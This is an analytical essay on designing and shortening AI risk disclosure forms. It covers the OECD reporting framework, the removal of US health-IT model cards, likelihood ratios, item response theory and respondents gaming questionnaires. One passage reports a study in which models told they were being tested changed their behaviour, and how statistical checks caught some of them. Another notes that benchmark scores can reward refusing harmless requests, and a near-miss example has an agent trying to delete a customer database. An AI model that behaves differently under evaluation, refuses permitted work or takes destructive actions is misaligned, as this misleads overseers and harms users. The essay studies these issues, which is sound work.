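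The OECD estimates that the form for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* takes three to four hours to complete, depending on what information is available and how much coordination is needed. If a model developer answers all 72 items, that comes to about three minutes each. In that time, a company can tick boxes and paste in a paragraph from an existing policy, but it can't find out something it doesn't already know. The new form has an optional line for staff time and costs, so the OECD may eventually be able to replace its estimate with real figures.

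Version 2.0 follows some of the review's advice. One follow-up asks who can approve a deployment, what evidence they need and what safeguards must be in place. Another asks who is ultimately accountable for decisions about AI risk. But the form doesn't ask whether safety staff are independent of product teams, and it mostly doesn't ask respondents to separate existing measures from planned ones. Most questions are followed by a field for naming "metrics used", but no question requires a result, so a company can name a benchmark without giving its score.

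Some overlap also remains. Two questions, twenty apart, ask whether the organisation uses international standards and have similar lists of boxes to tick. Two others ask which groups it deals with, first for reporting incidents and then for reducing risks, and offer nearly the same twelve choices. The repetition might help a reader spot careless respondents by their inconsistent answers, but that seems unlikely to be its purpose.

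The form also has many filter questions. Nineteen of the 43 follow-ups begin with "If yes", and the OECD lets organisations download the whole form beforehand, so they can see how much more they will have to write if they answer yes. In the household surveys, people learned to say no to avoid follow-ups like these. Companies filling in the OECD form may instead be tempted to say yes, which adds only one paragraph of writing and makes them look responsible. The reports are public, and few companies would want to announce that they don't train their staff.

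### What a ticked box is worth

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted under version 2.0 between June and September 2026. Organisations had submitted 25 in the whole of 2025. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 57 organisations had pledged to use the new form when it launched, so at least 26 of them had not reported by the end of September. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September to include them in its next analysis, but it has moved the deadline to 15 January 2027, so the full analysis is still to come.

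One clear gain in the early results is that readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they handle agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessing the whole system rather than just the model, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees.

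Free-text answers would have made these counts harder to produce. The gap between 20 and 8 is useful because it suggests that many organisations have a practice they can point to, but fewer have thought through what their agents could do. Some of the other twelve may assess the whole system and not have mentioned it.

Tick boxes have a drawback too, because they suggest the answer. Question 2, for example, lists 17 ways to find risks, including red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) by an independent third party. Suppose that 10 of 25 companies really use outside red teams. If the form asks an open question, six of the ten mention them, and no company falsely claims to use them. If the form gives a list, all ten tick the box, but so do three companies that once had a consultant review something.

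| | Companies that report it | Of these, how many do it | Wrong impressions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Tick box | 13 | 10 | 3 |

With these invented numbers, the list gives a slightly more accurate picture overall. It catches the four companies that forgot, as fixed lists seem to have done in the interviews in Liberia and Malawi. But a reader can no longer rely on a yes, since almost a quarter of the yeses are false. The number of companies reporting outside red teams also more than doubles from 2025 to 2026 without any company changing what it does, so the increase would not be evidence of progress.

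Large companies have a further advantage because, on several questions, respondents tick whatever applies to any of their AI products. A firm with a thousand products can truthfully tick nearly every box if one of them is well tested, while a firm with a single product can tick only what it does for that one. Some reporting organisations have a handful of internal research agents and others have agent features in thousands of product releases, so a full set of ticks could mean very different things. A customer choosing one product learns little from the ticks and would do better to read the written answers or ask about that product directly.

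### The model cards that American vendors can soon drop

The second case concerns American hospitals, which rely on federally certified software for electronic health records to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give its users 31 facts about the tool. These are officially called "source attributes", but the trade press often calls the set a model card.

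According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the 31 attributes included who built the tool, who paid for it, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data behind it, how its developer had validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency in charge, proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 in December 2025 and has now made it final. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 27 December, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. ONC had planned a sweeping overhaul of certification but "significantly scaled back its approach", according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health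 IT certification requirements*. It also put off its decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to health data, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The rule still removes the model cards' 31 attributes and the risk management requirement, along with 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

ONC argues that the rule as a whole will give developers more time for what doctors and hospitals need from their software, and that easier certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. It also wants to shift the programme towards modern standards for exchanging data. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports projected savings of $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost.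 It also isn't evidence of whether the cards were useful.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record software companies, was still studying the rule when it responded but was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations. Its members had to supply the model cards, so they are well placed to judge the work involved but less able to judge whether a doctor looking at a sepsis alert ever learned anything from a card.

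There is a reasonable argument for dropping the list. If hardly anybody opened the attributes, as often happens with information a click away from a busy screen, readers lose very little when they are removed. Some of the 31, such as who paid for the tool, would rarely change a doctor's mind. The rule also required only disclosure, so a vendor could meet it with a card that was complete but uninformative.

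The attributes could still be useful even if few doctors read them. A hospital committee choosing between two sepsis alerts needs to read them only once, and its decision affects every patient afterwards. Vendors may also have tested their tools more carefully because they knew they would have to publish something about the results. The rule also removes the duty to manage risks, so vendors lose two reasons to test carefully.

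Vendors may not end up answering fewer questions either. A hospital that used to read the standard list can send its own questionnaire. If 200 hospitals each send a vendor 20 questions, the vendor has 4,000 answers to write, compared with 31 under the old rule. A large hospital group can probably insist on answers, but a small rural hospital may not know what to ask. Many organisations already struggle to get this kind of information from their AI suppliers. So part of the saving could come from hospitals going without the information.

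### Redesigning a form and removing it

The OECD's streamlined form happens to have 31 numbered questions, the same number as the attributes ONC judged not worth requiring. The number evidently didn't decide either case. The OECD's scheme is voluntary and depends on companies wanting to take part, so the OECD tried to make the questions easier and the answers easier to compare. ONC runs a certification programme and could reduce the burden on vendors by deleting requirements.

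Removing a form reduces the work more reliably than redesigning it, but it also removes the good questions. ONC could have kept a few attributes, perhaps how the tool performed, on which patients, and when someone last checked. The group behind the ARRIVE checklist similarly picked ten essential items. A short list would have cut most of the writing and still given hospitals a common starting point. But ONC would have needed to know which attributes mattered, and it had only two years to find out.

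The OECD's redesign carries the risk that the form could grow a good deal even as its official number of questions falls. Each new concern can be added as another box, which is easier to justify than a whole new question. Version 2.0 already has boxes on AI agents, on agents interacting with each other and on testing in under-represented languages, none of which is unreasonable.

### What before-and-after data would show

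We don't yet know whether either revision made the information better or worse. The OECD could find out fairly easily, because some organisations will have answered both versions of its form. The list of pledges that the OECD (2026) published at the launch includes 14 of the 24 organisations in the Brookings review, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Comparing each of these 14 organisations' answers across the two versions avoids the problem that the second round attracted different companies. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round and were not on that list, so overall averages could shift just because some companies were missing.

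For each of the 14 organisations, researchers could take ten or so facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the company pays people who report security flaws or publishes test results for its main model. Raters would then look for each fact in both reports and mark it correct, wrong or missing. If version 2.0 made no difference, about half would improve by chance. At least 12 of the 14 would have to improve to make chance an unlikely explanation (a two-sided sign test at the 5% level), so a small gain would go undetected.

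Companies will also have changed their practices between the two reports, particularly on agents. The OECD could separate these changes from the effect of the form by giving a random half of next year's participants the old open wording for a few questions. Some customers could then read one report of each kind and describe what each company does, which would show whether the ticked boxes help or mislead them.

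The American case is harder to study because the rule applies to every certified vendor at once. Researchers could use software logs to see how often anyone opened the attributes, which would be enough to test the idea that nobody used them. To learn whether the cards were accurate, hospitals would need to compare a vendor's claimed performance with the tool's results on their own patients. After the change, researchers could compare vendors who keep publishing model cards with those who stop, but vendors with good results have more reason to continue, so their tools would probably look better even if the cards made no difference. Researchers would learn more by following the same hospitals over time to see whether they start buying tools that perform worse.

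All of this depends on having the old model cards for comparison. Vendors may be free to take them down from 27 December 2026, so researchers who want them should save copies before then.

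## How to measure whether a question separates safe from unsafe deployments

An agency that wants to cut a form down to its best questions, as ONC could have done with its 31 attributes, first has to identify them. It can use the same measures doctors use to evaluate diagnostic tests. These measure discrimination, which here means how strongly the answers differ between safe and unsafe deployments.

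### Measuring a single question

In an invented example, an official has forms from 1,000 deployments, 50 of which turned out to be unsafe. One question was "Can the system take irreversible actions without approval?" The deployers of 40 unsafe systems and 95 safe ones answered yes. Another question was whether the deployer had an AI ethics policy, and the deployers of 10 unsafe systems and 152 safe ones answered no.

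Sensitivity is the share of unsafe deployments with the warning answer, and specificity is the share of safe deployments without it. For the question about irreversible actions:

sensitivity = 40/50 = 80%

specificity = 855/950 = 90%

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the warning answer is among unsafe deployments than among safe ones:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80/0.10 = 8

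*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* derives from Bayes' theorem that the odds after an answer equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 50 to 950, or 0.053. Multiplying by 8, the ratio for a "yes", gives odds of 0.42, which is a probability of 0.42/1.42, or 30%. It's easy to multiply the 5% probability by 8 instead and mistakenly get 40%. A "no" has a ratio of (1 − 0.80)/0.90 = 0.22, which lowers the risk to 1.2%.

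Information gain puts both answers into one number, the average reduction in uncertainty from learning the answer. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains how to calculate it. If a deployment has probability *p* of being unsafe, the uncertainty in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. Since 13.5% of deployers answered yes, the gain is

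H(5%) − [0.135 × H(29.6%) + 0.865 × H(1.16%)] ≈ 0.286 − 0.197 ≈ 0.09 bits

A perfect question would gain all 0.286 bits, so this one gives almost a third of what there is to learn.

| Warning answer | Unsafe (of 50) | Safe (of 950) | Likelihood ratio | Risk after this answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions without approval | 40 | 95 | 8 | 30% | 0.09 bits |
| No AI ethics policy | 10 | 152 | 1.25 | 6% | 0.0004 bits |

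The official learns almost nothing from asking about the ethics policy. Learning that there is no policy raises the official's estimate of the risk from 5% to 6%, and learning that there is one lowers it to 4.8%. For comparison, *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* gives 3 as the usual minimum likelihood ratio for a medical test that supports a positive diagnosis.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common unsafe deployments are, but the information gain does. If half of all deployments were unsafe, the question about irreversible actions would still have a ratio of 8, but its gain would be 0.40 bits. A designer can therefore reuse a ratio from one sector in another, with some caution, but has to recalculate the gain.

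Dividing a question's information gain by the time it takes to answer accounts for respondents' limited time. If establishing what the system can do without approval takes two hours and looking up the ethics policy takes five minutes, the first question still gives about nine times as much information per hour.

### What false answers do

These calculations assumed that every deployer answered truthfully. If half of the 40 unsafe deployers who should answer yes answer no instead, the yes answers come from 20 unsafe and 95 safe deployments. The likelihood ratio falls to 4, the risk after a yes falls to 17%, and the risk after a no almost triples to 3.4%. The information gain falls from 0.09 to 0.02 bits, so lies from 2% of all deployers remove over three quarters of the question's information gain.

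More generally, if safe deployers are honest and a share *h* of the unsafe deployers who should say yes say no,

likelihood ratio = 8 × (1 − *h*)

If 35 of the 40 lie, the ratio is 1 and the answer is worthless.

A weaker question can therefore be more useful if someone can check the answer. Suppose one has a likelihood ratio of only 5, but everyone answers it truthfully because an official can compare the answer with the system's logs. It is better than a question whose ratio would be 8 if everyone answered honestly but falls to 4 because some lie. A checkable question is better whenever its ratio is more than (1 − *h*) times the ratio the other question would have with honest answers.

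An official could check the answer to the question about irreversible actions in several ways that would not work for "Do you take safety seriously?" The permission settings show what the system may do, and the logs show what it did and who approved it. A tester could ask a copy of the system to delete a file and see whether it waits for approval. The customer's contract may also list which actions need a person's consent.

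An official doesn't have to check every answer. If a false "no" saves a team *G* days of work when it succeeds and costs *L* days when someone catches it, lying doesn't pay once the chance of a check is higher than

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a lie saves 10 days and getting caught adds a 60-day delay, checking one answer in seven is enough to remove the expected gain from lying, provided that checks always find the lie. False pollution reports fell by 80% in the Gujarat trial. If lies about irreversible actions fell by the same proportion, from 20 to 4, the likelihood ratio would recover to 7.2. Rechecks were only one part of the Gujarat reforms, though, so they might achieve less alone.

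### Two good questions can repeat each other

The ten questions with the highest likelihood ratios may not make the best ten-question form, because some may repeat the same information. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, combines several tests by multiplying their ratios, but this works only if the tests' errors are independent. If the form also asked "Can the system delete data or send payments without sign-off?" and exactly the same 135 deployers answered yes, multiplying 8 by 8 would put their risk at 77%. The second answer adds no information, so the risk is still 30%.

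Benish gives a formula for the information from two tests that takes account of overlap:

gain from A and B = gain from A + extra gain from B once A is known

The repeated question adds no information. Suppose another question, on a different topic, gets a warning answer from 25 unsafe and 95 safe deployments. It is weaker than the first question, with a gain of 0.034 bits on its own. But if its errors are independent of the first question's, it adds 0.025 bits, so it is a better addition to the questionnaire than the repeat.

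Stepwise selection applies this idea to a whole form. The designer starts with the most informative question, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new information, until the next question would add too little to be worth the time. Choosing ten of the 106 questions on Canada's form this way takes 1,015 comparisons, while trying every combination would mean comparing about 32 trillion sets.

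Aid organisations have used this approach for years to identify poor households. A full assessment can take an interviewer several hours, so statisticians search a long national survey for 10 to 30 questions that predict poverty, such as what the roof is made of. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) reports that statisticians typically choose the questions by stepwise regression and then test the resulting scorecard on households they left out of the analysis.

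Stepwise selection can miss questions that matter only in combination. For example, a system that acts without approval may be harmless if it can't access anything important, and a system with access to the payroll may be harmless if a person approves every payment. Neither question looks very informative alone, so the procedure may reject both. Benish notes that two tests together can give more information than the sum of what each gives separately. A designer who suspects such a combination can enter both questions as a single candidate.

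### Choosing questions to suit the respondent

The best question may also depend on who is answering. "Do you have a security policy?" might separate careless companies from average ones but be no use for telling average companies from excellent ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes this with two numbers for each question. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use, the probability of a good answer is

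*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the respondent's underlying level, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination. A respondent whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of giving a good answer. The higher *a* is, the more sharply that chance rises with θ. How precisely the answer locates the respondent is

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

Suppose the security policy question has a difficulty of −3, a question about whether outsiders have recently tested the system by attacking it has a difficulty of 0, and both have a discrimination of 2. An average company (θ = 0) almost certainly has a policy, so the policy question's information is 0.01, compared with 1 for the question about outside testing. For a company at θ = −3, the two values are swapped.

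An adaptive questionnaire uses this to choose each question. It starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates the estimate of θ after each answer, and picks the question most informative at the new estimate. In a simulation with health questionnaires, *Electronic Quality of Life Assessment Using Computer-Adaptive Testing* found that adaptive versions matched the reliability of two standard forms with 43% and 75% fewer questions.

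How short a questionnaire can be depends on how its answers will be used. Another simulation, reported in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of a society for quality-of-life research, stopped adaptive questionnaires about anxiety and depression earlier. This cut the number of questions by 21% and 43%, but the scores were off by more than the smallest difference that matters to patients. Even so, stopping earlier would have wrongly classified only one of the 535 participants as not depressed. A form that is too short to track a company's progress from year to year may therefore still be long enough for deciding whether to approve a deployment.

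Adaptive forms are harder to use for AI risk. A team needs to see the questions in advance to collect the records. But if it can see how each answer determines the next question, it will be tempted to avoid follow-up questions, like the survey respondents who learned to answer no. Fitting the model also takes a lot of data. Since θ is whatever the answers have in common, a form made up mostly of policy questions would measure how well a company writes policies.

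### What shrinking AI benchmarks shows

AI researchers have recently used the same methods to shorten benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for AI models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject. On some widely used benchmarks, under 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. The benchmarks tested, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it also refuses harmless ones. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score, with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. This cut the cost of running those three benchmarks by 97–99%.

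The advantage of adaptive selection over random selection disappeared as the tests got longer. With 50 questions, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two ways of choosing questions by how much information they provide and found that neither reliably beat random selection at any test length. Careful selection therefore seems to help most when a test has to be very short.

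The safety results also suggest that a questionnaire shouldn't combine all its answers into a single score. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones, so a model could raise its average score by refusing more requests of both kinds. A questionnaire with a single score could likewise reward AI teams for restricting a system so much that it becomes useless.

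*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a method much like the stepwise procedure above. It starts with the question most closely related to the full score, then adds questions with a high ratio of relevance (the information a question shares with the full score) to redundancy (the average information it shares with the questions already chosen). A statistical model then predicts the full score from the chosen questions and pairs of them. With results from 30 earlier models, the method predicted scores well from 5% of the questions, but it worked poorly when there were very few earlier models.

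All of these researchers had an easier problem than the designer of an AI risk questionnaire. They were trying to predict a model's score on the full benchmark, which they could find out by running all the questions. A designer wants to predict harm, and for most deployments nobody has recorded whether any occurred. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their short tests reproduce the benchmark's scores but don't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

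A designer could still apply these methods to the completed forms alone. That might produce ten or so questions whose answers predict the other 310 answers on a vendor's form. If those answers are mostly guesses and boilerplate, the short form would reproduce them in much less time, but it wouldn't make anyone better at spotting unsafe systems.

Ling and colleagues warn that questions chosen using older models may be less informative about newer, more capable ones. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that benchmarks selected without considering a particular group predicted results on that group no better than randomly selected benchmarks did. Ten questions chosen because they predicted privacy breaches might similarly fail to predict what an AI agent does with a company's bank account.

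### Finding out which deployments were unsafe

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing which deployments were unsafe, and serious harms are rare. When there are few unsafe deployments, some questions will seem to identify them just by chance. Suppose an official has 100 deployments, five of them unsafe, and a form with 320 questions that have nothing to do with safety. If each question gets a warning answer for a random 10% of deployments, about 26 of the questions will get warning answers for at least two of the five unsafe ones. Those questions will appear to have likelihood ratios of about 4 or more.

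This has happened in medicine with far more data. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* describes a 1985 study by Harrell and colleagues of 2,113 heart patients, 208 of whom died of cardiovascular causes. Stepwise selection from 30 possible risk factors produced models that did very poorly on another 2,113 patients, and different random samples led to quite different models. Harrell and colleagues concluded that a study needs at least ten deaths for every factor it considers.

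*How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* explains that this count includes the factors that the procedure later drops. By this rule, selecting from all 320 questions would require 3,200 unsafe deployments, or 64,000 deployments in total if 5% are unsafe. The 50 unsafe deployments in the example would be enough to consider only five questions. The designer therefore has to cut most of the questions by judgment before looking at any outcomes, and then test the remaining ones on new deployments.

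Many incidents also go unreported. If this happens at random, it distorts the measurement only moderately. For example, if half of the 50 unsafe deployments are wrongly recorded as safe, the likelihood ratio for irreversible actions falls from 8 to about 6.8.

Underreporting distorts the results more when the companies that report incidents differ from the rest. Suppose keeping detailed logs has no effect on safety, and half of all companies keep them. Companies with logs notice and report 80% of their unsafe deployments, and those without logs report 20%. Keeping logs will then appear to have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for an unsafe deployment, and a questionnaire designer who trusts the data will penalise companies for keeping them. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes, errors in the final diagnosis can make a test look either better or worse than it is.

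When no perfect test for a disease exists, medical researchers often ask a panel of experts to decide who has it. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) surveys this practice. An AI regulator could similarly have a panel judge whether a few hundred deployments are safe by closely examining logs, contracts and the results of its own tests. The panel shouldn't see the completed questionnaires, because answers to questions the experts already considered informative would influence their verdicts, and those questions would then seem to predict the verdicts.

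A panel can estimate the probability that a deployment is unsafe instead of having to call it safe or unsafe. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, point out that forcing experts to give a yes or no can bias the estimated accuracy of a test. If the panel thinks a deployment is 60% likely to be unsafe, the official can count it as 0.6 of an unsafe deployment and 0.4 of a safe one.

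**Checking some of the "no" answers.** An official who investigates only deployments with the warning answer ("yes") can't learn how many unsafe ones the question misses. In the example, investigating the 135 "yes" answers would find 40 unsafe deployments but miss the other 10, which are among the 865 "no" answers. The question would then seem to have a sensitivity of 100%.

*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, shows a way around this. Every child with a positive result got a full heart scan, and so did a random sample of those with negative results. At least two members of a panel read each scan without knowing the screening result. The researchers then estimated statistically how many cases there were among the children without a full scan. An official who checks a random fifth of the 865 no answers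 would expect to find two unsafe deployments, and multiplying by five gives the missing 10. An estimate based on two cases is imprecise, though, and there is about an 11% chance of finding none. The same checks would also discourage deployers from lying.

**Near misses**, events that could have caused harm but didn't, should be more common than harms. For example, an agent might try to delete a customer database and fail only because someone revoked its access the day before. Counting near misses would give designers more cases to work with, if near misses have the same causes as accidents. But companies that keep good logs will record more of them, which is the same problem as with unreported incidents. A regulator could avoid this by running the same staged tests on a random sample of deployments and counting the failures.

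### When respondents learn the scoring

Once officials use a few questions to make decisions, deployers have a strong reason to learn which answers count. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines a poverty questionnaire that Colombia used to decide who got subsidised health insurance. Each family's answers produced a score from 0 to 100, and urban families needed 47 or less to qualify. The questionnaire covered about 18 million people in poorer urban areas between 1994 and 2003.

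Local officials learned the scoring formula sometime after July 1997. After that, far more families scored at or just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it. National surveys, where nobody gained from a low score, showed no such difference, so the difference didn't reflect a real change in poverty. In some municipalities, many families interviewed in the same month had almost identical answers, and 97% of those families scored below the cutoff.

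In most cases the final score matched the answers, so whoever cheated mostly changed the answers rather than the score, and checking the arithmetic on the forms wouldn't have caught them. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget.

A researcher could look for the same pattern in Canada's published impact assessments, which would be an unusual number of projects just above the 80% threshold for mitigation points. That alone wouldn't prove cheating, because a team could reach 80% honestly by adding one more safeguard.

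The cheating was less obvious in Colombian municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers, which suggests that outside scrutiny helps. Publishing the answers to AI forms might have some of the same effect, because employees and users could spot false ones.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how data that people can manipulate become less informative as decisions depend on them more. A short form might lose accuracy once it comes into use, because each of its ten answers counts for so much. A likelihood ratio measured when nothing depended on the answers will probably be too high, so an official should give the answer less weight than the ratio implies, or measure the ratio again after the form has been in use for a year.

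Longer forms may not be safer from manipulation. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) examines how to decide who counts as poor when the officials applying the rule may be corrupt. It finds that using more indicators makes the rule statistically more accurate if everyone follows it, but also harder to enforce, so the poor may end up worse served. This is another reason to keep an AI form short enough for a regulator to check.

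Changing the questions makes it harder to prepare false answers. In 1994, the exam-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take a computerised adaptive exam for American graduate schools. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that together they memorised 70–80% of its questions. The testing service briefly suspended the exam and changed it so that fewer students would see any one question.

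A regulator could publish 60 good questions and tell each company which ten to answer, with evidence, only after it applies. The company would then have to be ready for any of them. Item response theory can place respondents on the same scale even when they answered different questions. Keeping the 60 questions secret and showing each company only its ten would be less realistic, because companies would share the questions with each other, as Kaplan's employees did, and many official forms have to be public.

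Statistics can expose some false answers too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for answer patterns that were improbable for a model of that level, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. At a setting that also flagged 10% of honest models, the method caught at least 80% of the models that changed their behaviour on only some questions. It caught 35% of those that changed it on all of them, because a model that is cautious on every question looks like an ordinary cautious model. A vendor who gives the most favourable answer to every question would probably escape detection for the same reason.

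To catch those models, the researchers compared each one with its own earlier results. A buyer could similarly ask about a vendor whose answers have suddenly improved since last year.

Learning how a questionnaire is scored can be useful. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* gives the example of a student who "games" a test by studying and learns something. Adding a real approval step so that a team can truthfully say its system takes no irreversible actions alone makes the system safer, but downloading an ethics policy to get a better answer does not. Designers should prefer questions where the easiest way to get a good answer is to fix the problem.

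### Testing a question before using it

Most designers won't have outcome data when they write a form, but they can still reject many bad questions by asking three things about each draft.

**Would any answer change the decision?** Suppose missing an unsafe deployment is ten times as bad as having to do a detailed review. An official should then order a review whenever the risk is above 10%. A yes to the question about irreversible actions raises the estimated risk from 5% to 30%, so the official orders a review. The answer to the question about an ethics policy leaves the estimate between 4.8% and 6.2%, so the official doesn't order one either way. A weak question could still change the decision in combination with others, but it would take about ten independent warning answers with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 to match one with a ratio of 8.

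**Do the answers vary?** A question that every company answers the same way can't separate safe deployments from unsafe ones. Researchers who shorten benchmarks usually remove such questions first. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, discards questions on which models' scores hardly differ. A questionnaire designer can find these questions by trying the form on 20 or 30 companies.

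This test needs an exception for rare but decisive answers. If the answer to a question about controlling weapons is yes for two deployments out of 1,000, and both are unsafe, the question's information gain is only 0.009 bits, a tenth of the gain from the question about irreversible actions. But a yes is enough to classify those two as unsafe. Information gain also doesn't account for how bad an outcome is, as Benish points out, so a leaked address and a death count equally.

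A question's designer should be able to name the log, test or contract that would show an answer to be false. If nothing could, the question probably needs rewriting.

Nobody can check the answer to "Have you considered the effects on vulnerable groups?" The question also fails the other two tests, because nearly everyone will say yes and no official would refuse a system over the answer. A better version would be "For which group of users did the system make the most errors in your latest test, and what was the error rate?" The rates will differ between companies, and a team that has never run such a test would have to say so. An official can rerun the test, and a high enough rate would be a reason to refuse the system.

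## Short risk screens tested against later outcomes

Insurers, bank regulators and doctors have records of what later happened to the companies, banks and patients they asked about, while designers of AI forms mostly don't. Researchers in all three fields have used these records to test how well a few questions can predict outcomes.

### Security questionnaires and insurance claims

A vendor's AI questionnaire is most similar to the security questionnaire that companies fill out when they apply for cyber insurance. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched companies' answers to one such questionnaire with their insurance claims. The questionnaire, a self-assessment from the insurance broker and consultancy, has hundreds of questions, most of them yes-or-no. Its analysts identified which companies had made a claim or reported an incident between November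 2020 and November 2021. For each safeguard, they divided the incident rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had the same incident rate, so the answer has no predictive value.

The best predictor, at 5.58, was whether a company's software automatically enforces secure settings on its systems, a form of hardening. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, scored much lower, although it was among the three controls that insurers brought up most. Requiring it for remote logins scored 1.25. Requiring it for administrators scored 0.85, and for the most sensitive data 0.84, which means companies with either requirement had slightly more incidents. Requiring it in all three cases scored 1.44, still lower than any of the ten best single questions.

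Marsh McLennan concludes that multifactor authentication works only when a company uses it everywhere. That may be right, but companies might also adopt it because they are attractive targets, or say they use it when only some of their staff do. The report gives neither the number of companies nor margins of error, so the differences could also be due to chance.

The published figures do allow a rough estimate of what each answer would tell an insurer. Overall, 9.6% of companies had an incident. If that rate also holds for the companies that answered each question, the results are:

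| Safeguard | Score | Companies without it | Incident rate without it | Incident rate with it | Share of all incidents at companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hardening | 5.58 | 4% | 45% | 8% | 19% |
| Software to control administrator rights | 2.92 | 65% | 12% | 4% | 84% |
| Advanced protection for laptops and servers | 2.23 | 18% | 18% | 8% | 33% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 76% | 11% | 5% | 87% |
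| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 11% | 16% | 9% | 18% |

A company without automatic hardening is a very high risk, but so few companies lack it that an insurer asking only about hardening would miss about four in five incidents. Asking only about administrator rights would catch most incidents but flag two thirds of all companies. A useful short form would have to combine several questions. But the analysts tested the questions one at a time, and they warn that the scores can't be multiplied because companies with one safeguard tend to have others. The study therefore identifies good candidates for a ten-question form but doesn't show how well such a form would work.

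About half of companies (53%) aimed to fix the most severe class of flaws within a week, and the question about this target scored 1.57. Only 24% aimed to fix the next most severe class as quickly, and that question scored 2.19. The more demanding question separated companies better, perhaps because only a well-run security team can say yes to it.

The report doesn't say whether every company answered before its incident, and a company might well have changed its answers after an attack. Companies that monitor their networks closely should notice more attacks, yet monitoring still scored 2.19. The firm sells both insurance and security advice, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis with other choices because the data are private.

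An insurer can also measure security instead of asking about it. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports a statistically significant correlation between incidents and the security data of Bitsight, a company that sells such data. Vendors can't improve those figures by changing their questionnaire answers. No public study seems to have tested whether questionnaire answers add anything once a buyer has such data, or to have matched answers on standard vendor questionnaires with later breaches. A shared dataset would help. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) reports a focus group in which underwriters, claims specialists and other insurance professionals discussed creating one for their industry.

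### Predicting which banks would fail

Bank regulators have been adding questions for much longer than AI regulators. British banks' regulatory returns could contain around 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. When officials were planning the original returns, George Blunden of the Bank of England wrote on a memo that "we are in danger of becoming excessively complicated".

These figures come from a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, republished by BIS, an organisation of central banks. Haldane and Madouros compared two measures of a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The leverage ratio divides capital by the bank's total assets. The risk-weighted ratio gives safe assets less weight than risky ones, which should make it more informative.

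The sample was about 100 banks that had over $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed a government rescue. The risk-weighted ratios of these 37 weren't significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

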